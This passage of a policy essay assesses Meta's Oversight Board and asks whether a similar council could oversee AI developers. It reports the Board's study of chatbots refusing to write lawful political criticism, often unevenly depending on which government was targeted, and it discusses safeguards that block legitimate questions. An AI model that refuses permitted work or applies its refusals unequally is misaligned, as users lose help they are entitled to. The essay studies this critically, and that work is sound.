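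The same table shows why a percentage is a poor measure of importance. The Board had asked Meta to publish a list of the organisations and people it designates as dangerous, or at least some examples, so that users could understand the rule against supporting them. Meta declined, and a percentage counts that refusal the same as a refusal to reword a help page.

The figure also does not establish whether Meta would have made a change anyway, or whether the change helped users. Chu criticises the Board for tracking implementation but not its effects, though there is at least one partial exception. Instagram posts with the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei") rose 29 percent after a 2022 decision, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (mr-branding, 2025), a blog summary of the five-year report. The protests could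 explain some of that increase.

The evidence of the Board's influence is better on government requests. In a 2021 case about the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, the Board recommended that Meta tell users when it removes their posts at a government's request. Meta agreed. Civil society groups had campaigned on the issue for years without success, so the Board probably made a difference. Turner credits the Board's guidance with more specific notices about removals under local law. Over one year, notification rates rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram.

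### Whether human rights now come first

Fertmann's doctoral thesis, *Menschenrechtssozialisation auf Online-Plattformen* ("human rights socialisation on online platforms", 2026), examines the Board's reasoning rather than its success rate. It covers the Board's founding documents, 65 decisions and four advisory opinions from 2020 to 2024. Fertmann uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea of secondary rules, which determine what counts as a valid rule and who may change or apply it, to ask where the Board thinks its authority comes from.

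He finds that the Board was at first bound to Meta's internal rules but increasingly relied on international human rights standards, which it now places above the company's terms. It has gradually narrowed Meta's discretion by mediating between the company, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. If he is right, the leading cases have both corrected mistakes and changed the standard by which people judge Meta's rules.

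Chu is much less impressed and describes the Board's use of human rights law as inconsistent and superficial. She does report cases that support Fertmann. When Meta removed two posts showing a bare-chested couple, the Board objected to the nudity rule itself because it discriminated by sex. But in 2021 the Board let Meta remove a South African post with a racial slur and a video of people in blackface as the Dutch folklore figure Zwarte Piet. Chu notes that human rights law would not allow a state to ban all such expression, but the Board reasoned that a social media company may go further.

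Her most telling example concerns warning screens. In 2022 the Board accepted one on a video of a wounded person in Sudan, then rejected one on an image of a dead body in Ukraine. It cited the Sudan decision in the Ukraine case without explaining the difference.

Both accounts can be right, since a body may rank human rights first and still apply them unevenly. The slur and blackface decisions also come from early in the period Fertmann studied, before much of the shift he describes. His claim about Meta's discretion is harder to establish from the Board's decisions, which show more about its reasoning than about the company's behaviour. Fertmann had also helped develop the case for platform councils, and Schulz supervised the thesis, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Congratulations, Martin Fertmann!* reports. Chu's more sceptical reading is therefore useful for balance.

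### The European alternative

Chu compares the Board with the out-of-court dispute settlement bodies that the DSA introduced. National Digital Services Coordinators check these bodies' independence and expertise, then certify them for five years at a time. Unlike the Board, they must review every eligible complaint. One of them, the Appeals Centre Europe, hears disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube.

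Chu concludes that these bodies have a stronger claim to legitimacy, mainly because they rest on public law and need outside certification. But their decisions do not bind the platforms and need not be published, and they have no mandate to recommend changes to a company's rules. A user who wants a post back has a much better chance of a hearing at one of these bodies than at the Board. The Board's design is still better suited to the aim Kettemann and Fertmann had in mind, which was to improve a company's whole system. Chu compares legal rules and procedures, so her article cannot show which model helps users more in practice.

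In Europe, the dispute bodies could handle ordinary complaints while the Board concentrates on leading cases. But they are not fully separate. The Board's trust used money from Meta to provide the one-time funding that set up the Appeals Centre, which now judges disputes about Facebook. The Centre's chief executive used to work for the Board, and its directors include three of the trustees.

### Fact-checking and Community Notes

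In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its US fact-checking programme and replace it with Community Notes, which let users add context to other people's posts. This change was far larger than any the Board could order in a single case, and Meta did not need the Board's consent. The Board's co-chair Michael McConnell commented publicly within days. Fortune (2025) asked Meta about his points but received no response before publication.

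In the second half of 2025, after Meta had already given up fact-checking in the United States, the Board agreed to give a formal advisory opinion on a narrower question, the global expansion of Community Notes. Turner writes that the opinion was to advise Meta on which factors to consider in the expansion and how to weigh them.

In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that the Board had flagged human rights risks in the expansion. By September, Meta was planning to test the system in 16 Latin American countries. The Board saw benefits for free expression but again warned of the risks, according to the German news report *Meta* (2026). The Board could influence how Meta introduced the new system, but it could not make Meta keep the old one. The 75 percent adoption rate doesn't capture this limit because it covers only the Board's recommendations, not decisions Meta made by itself.

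In a statement of 20 October, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) addressed Meta's handling of the Brazilian elections and of an Instagram account called "No Kings", the name of a protest movement against Donald Trump. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression. A full ruling might come too late to affect an election campaign. The board can publish a statement while the campaign is still under way, but the statement does not oblige Meta to do anything.

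## Whether the model could work for AI developers

Kettemann and Fertmann wrote their proposals for social media companies. Neither their 2021 study nor Kettemann and Schulz's 2023 conclusions contain a worked-out version for AI developers, the companies that train and offer general-purpose AI models. The plans for AI discussed below come from other people.

Kettemann treats social media companies and AI developers as related. Kettemann and Schulz quote the rules of Midjourney, an AI company, under which disrespectful users can lose access to the service. But those rules govern how customers behave, and the harder question about an AI developer is how its model behaves. *Datenherrschaft und Kommunikationsgovernance als Demokratieschutz* (Kettemann, 2022) comes closer to that question. Kettemann wants democracies to ensure a minimum of participation in private decisions that affect people's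 rights. He writes that the core issue is how to build institutions that reconnect private and hybrid orders, and the ways people use AI, to society's values. Platform councils serve the same aim, but they are not necessarily the right institution for AI.

Some of his argument for councils also applies to AI developers. Nobody elects them, yet they decide which lawful things their models will say, and governments would be poor judges of what a chatbot may say about them. The argument about leaving applies less well, because a conversation with a chatbot has no audience and a user who switches to a competitor leaves nobody behind. On the other hand, many people use a model they never chose, because a bank or a software firm has built it into a product, and they may not know whose model it is.

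### The case made by members of the Oversight Board

The idea of an outside body for AI developers is older than the current debate. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier asked what such a board should be responsible for, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions, whether those decisions should bind the company, and what resources it would need. Kettemann and Fertmann had asked much the same about platform councils, and Schuett and his co-authors named Meta's Oversight Board as an existing AI ethics board. But their concerns included risks very different from disputes over Facebook posts, such as failures in critical infrastructure and models that seek power.

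In July 2026, two members of the Oversight Board, Yoshino and Lemos, argued that AI companies should learn from it. They were responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called for both legislation and self-governance by the industry. They think effective oversight has three requirements:

- Overseers must be independent and come from different regions and cultures. They need the power to bind the company, control over their own membership, and funding the company cannot take back.
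- They must apply standards that the company cannot change for convenience, such as a charter or international human rights law.
- They must publish their decisions and explain how they reached them, and the public must be able to see how the company responded.

The Oversight Board does not fully meet this list itself, since Meta appoints the trustees who appoint its members.

Suzanne Nossel, another member, also draws on her experience there to assess what AI oversight would require. The title of her article *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' song. The image suits the demand for standards that a company cannot drop when they become inconvenient. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, on the Board's website, she objects that the document setting out Anthropic's principles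 for its model Claude gives users no rights and offers no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims.

On 1 October the Board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the letter called for oversight bodies that have a diverse membership, do not work in isolation and are independent of the companies they oversee.

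All these authors belong to the Oversight Board, which would gain from the transfer. A second client could make it less dependent on Meta. In *Working in Partnership*, the Board recommends its framework to other technology companies. AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, a summary of an Engadget report, cites an unnamed source who said that some AI companies had privately signalled openness to working with the Board. Meta had so far declined to move the process forward. The Board's members know better than most how a company can limit its overseers, but they have less reason to ask whether AI needs a different kind of institution.

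Anthropic already has a body meant to hold it to its mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust appoints some of the company's directors, and its appointees now make up a majority of the board. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" but object that its governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders keep little-understood powers to override it.

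On paper, the trust is stronger than the Oversight Board, because a majority of directors can change a company's direction. But outsiders have no way to challenge its decisions, and without published reasons they can hardly tell how it uses its influence. It is also not a platform council by Kettemann and Fertmann's definition, because it chooses directors rather than writing, applying or monitoring rules.

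Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the Oversight Board's creation from inside Facebook, doubts that formal power is enough. In the podcast conversation *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), she recalled that OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but that he returned after employees revolted.

In the same conversation, Yoshino explained why no other platform had joined the Oversight Board. Competitors saw it as belonging to Meta, worried about confidentiality and expected Meta to get the credit. They could also read its published opinions for free. He concluded that a body founded by one AI company would probably not attract others, so each company would need its own. Ideally, several companies would pay from the beginning.

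This counts against starting an industry-wide council with one or two companies, as Kettemann and Fertmann suggested for platforms. Publishing its reasons makes a council accountable, but it also lets other companies benefit without paying, so an industry-wide body may need a law that makes every large developer contribute.

### A chatbot that refuses to criticise a government

The Oversight Board is experienced with political speech, so a chatbot that refuses to write criticism of a government is a favourable case for testing whether the council model would work for AI developers. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies in March 2026. Two were for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for material that justified or depicted violence.

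The requests concerned leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. With four targets in each place and five repetitions, the Board collected 13,524 answers.

The models refused 34 percent of requests for criticism in the restrictive group and 14 percent in the permissive group. They refused 41 percent of requests for an opinion in both groups, and almost all requests involving violence. Every request came from an internet address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

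Using a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, places and targets, the Board also estimated that the odds of refusing to write criticism were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group (confidence interval 2.75 to 27). The interval is wide, probably because ten places are a small sample.

Taiwan's refusal rate was the fifth highest, above that of one restrictive country. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, so restrictive laws there cannot explain the rate. The models may have learned to avoid topics that are controversial in their training data, or developers may have trained them to be cautious about those topics. The Board says it cannot determine the cause.

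The results for individual models may be unreliable because the report gives conflicting figures. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for criticism, but a table lists a 25 percent refusal rate for Taiwan. Figures for several other models also conflict. The table's rates still average just under 14 percent for the permissive group, which supports that half of the main comparison.

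The study also does not show exactly what chatbot users experience. The Board accessed the models through programming interfaces, switched off the cloud providers' additional safety filters and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly.

Suppose that someone in Brisbane asks a chatbot for a flyer against the Chinese government and it refuses. The user could complain to a council but would have little evidence. A complaint about Facebook can point to a post and a decision to remove it, whereas the chatbot user has only one answer, and a second attempt might produce a different one. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote three of the five flyers the Board requested against Japan's then prime minister.

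Unequal treatment shows up only when someone repeats a request with a different target. One model wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping. One of its refusals to write a flyer against Turkey's president cited a rule that supposedly covered any political figure, "regardless of country".

A council would therefore have to accept complaints from organisations that can run such tests, including on behalf of people who never use the product. Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, helped lead its study. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that the public needs ways to organise, a separation of powers and independent information to challenge AI companies. They also warn that the people a general-purpose model affects change as new uses appear. This makes it harder to decide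 in advance who should sit on a council.

To judge the complaint, the council would need to know which version of the model answered and what hidden instructions and filters the company had added. It would also need the company's test results and any relevant government requests. Outsiders cannot gather this information on their own. The council also cannot rely on the reasons a chatbot gives for refusing, which the Oversight Board calls an unreliable explanation of its behaviour.

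The Board would judge cases by international human rights law, which protects the right to seek, receive and impart information. This standard is easier to apply to a deleted post than to a refused request. The user in Brisbane can still write the flyer, and freedom of expression probably does not include a right to a company's help with it.

The complaint is stronger if it concerns unequal treatment. A developer can reasonably keep its model out of politics altogether, but it would struggle to justify a model that helps people protest against the British king but refuses to help them protest against the Thai king. The developer's own promises could serve as a second standard. Anthropic, for instance, says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed.

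The remedy is the hardest part to transfer. Meta can restore a post, but ordering an AI developer to produce one flyer would achieve very little, because the next person to ask would get the same refusal. If the refusals come from training, the developer may not know which step caused them. Retraining could affect other behaviour, and the problem could return in the next version.

A useful ruling would instead direct the developer to publish its policy on political criticism, test each new version with matched requests and report the results. The Board similarly recommends that developers disclose government requests, tell users when a law or company policy has influenced an answer, and look for human rights problems at every stage from the choice of training data onwards.

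In the Oversight Board's system, all of this would be non-binding, and the power to restore or remove posts would apply to almost nothing. Yoshino told Frazier and Klonick that the Board's recommendations have had more impact than its binding decisions, which is encouraging, but that impact depended on Meta's willingness to adopt them. A council for AI developers would need a different binding power, perhaps to require a company to test for a problem the council has identified and publish the results by a fixed date. Such a council would resemble the commission on rules that Kettemann and Schulz proposed in 2023 more than a court for individual complaints.

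### Harm that comes before any complaint

Yoshino and Lemos demand accountability before a catastrophe, and the risks they list include biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. However, they base their advice on the Oversight Board's case review, which mostly starts after the company has acted. A user can wait for a ruling on a refused flyer, but a later ruling is of little use to the victims if a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

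Klonick said the Oversight Board deals with users' rights, whereas Anthropic's trust is about the safety of humanity. Yoshino replied that AI needs both approaches and that the Board's principles of governance would transfer best. On questions of rights, he prefers international human rights law to ethics, which he finds too subjective and insular.

His reply works better for the structure of a council than for the standard it would apply. Human rights law protects life, but it has no rule for how much help with a pathogen is too much, or how well a model must resist misuse before its release. It is more useful for judging whether a safeguard goes too far, such as by blocking legitimate questions from chemists or security researchers, because it already requires restrictions to be proportionate. The demand for published reasons is also a problem, since a detailed account of how a model helped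 with a weapon could help another attacker.

Outside evaluators who work inside the companies are better suited to assessing dangerous capabilities, because they can test a model before anyone complains. Several AI companies called for such arrangements in 2026. In response, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree. The evaluators would examine the models, serious incidents and the companies' training and safety practices.

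Evaluators can find out what a model is able to do, but this does not settle which risks the public should accept for which benefits. A council could discuss that question and press the company to explain what it did after a warning.

So far, people who favour evaluation and people who favour a human rights approach seem to work largely apart. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters on AI oversight and found that relatively few people had signed more than one. Two of the letters focus on independent evaluation. Another focuses on human rights and has 84 signatories, mostly from the global majority (roughly, the countries outside Europe and North America). Pielemeier has a stake in the comparison because he heads the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind the human rights letter.

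### Which laws a council could complement

AI companies may not set up councils voluntarily any time soon. Klonick says other platforms considered creating oversight boards but saw no need, because their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino fears that AI companies will also wait for a crisis. He sees no evidence that the Oversight Board has protected Meta from regulation or slowed the DSA, and he expects law to play a large part in governing AI. His point about the DSA is fair, but it is much harder to know whether the Board discouraged lawmakers from proposing other laws.

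An article in Just Security argues against trusting either states or companies and recommends several layers of oversight, including independent boards, civil society watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils. Without a law requiring disclosure, though, these bodies would see only what companies chose to show them.

A council would have a fairly clear role wherever the DSA's rules for very large services cover a chatbot. It could help with the required risk assessments, as Berger and colleagues suggested for platforms. For a chatbot, it could propose matched tests like the Oversight Board's and comment on the results. The DSA's out-of-court dispute bodies would probably help less, because they mainly handle disputes over posts and accounts.

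taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reports that the German states want to regulate providers of AI-based information systems through a new media treaty. This route is closest to Kettemann's argument, because Germany already has broadcasting councils and constitutional limits on state rules for lawful opinions. A treaty could require developers to publish a policy on political content and let a council of this kind review it. That would give the council a legal basis without having the state judge individual answers.

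The US Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers this concern speculative and contrasts it with the real problem the Oversight Board documented. The statement would probably not cover the refused flyer, since a request for a flyer is not a factual question. It would also let a government agency decide which answers are ideological, which is the kind of state control over speech that platform councils are meant to avoid. A council would fit better as an alternative to this policy than as an addition to it.

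Compulsory outside testing would address dangerous capabilities most directly. According to Pielemeier, the Evaluator Forum's signatories want the conditions for credible evaluation to become increasingly standardised, codified and enforced. If a test shows that a release would be too dangerous, a public authority should have the power to stop it, because courts can review the authority's decision and a parliament can change its mandate. A council could then examine whether the developer's safeguards restrict lawful uses more than the danger requires. To do this, it would need access to the evaluators' findings, including parts too sensitive to publish.
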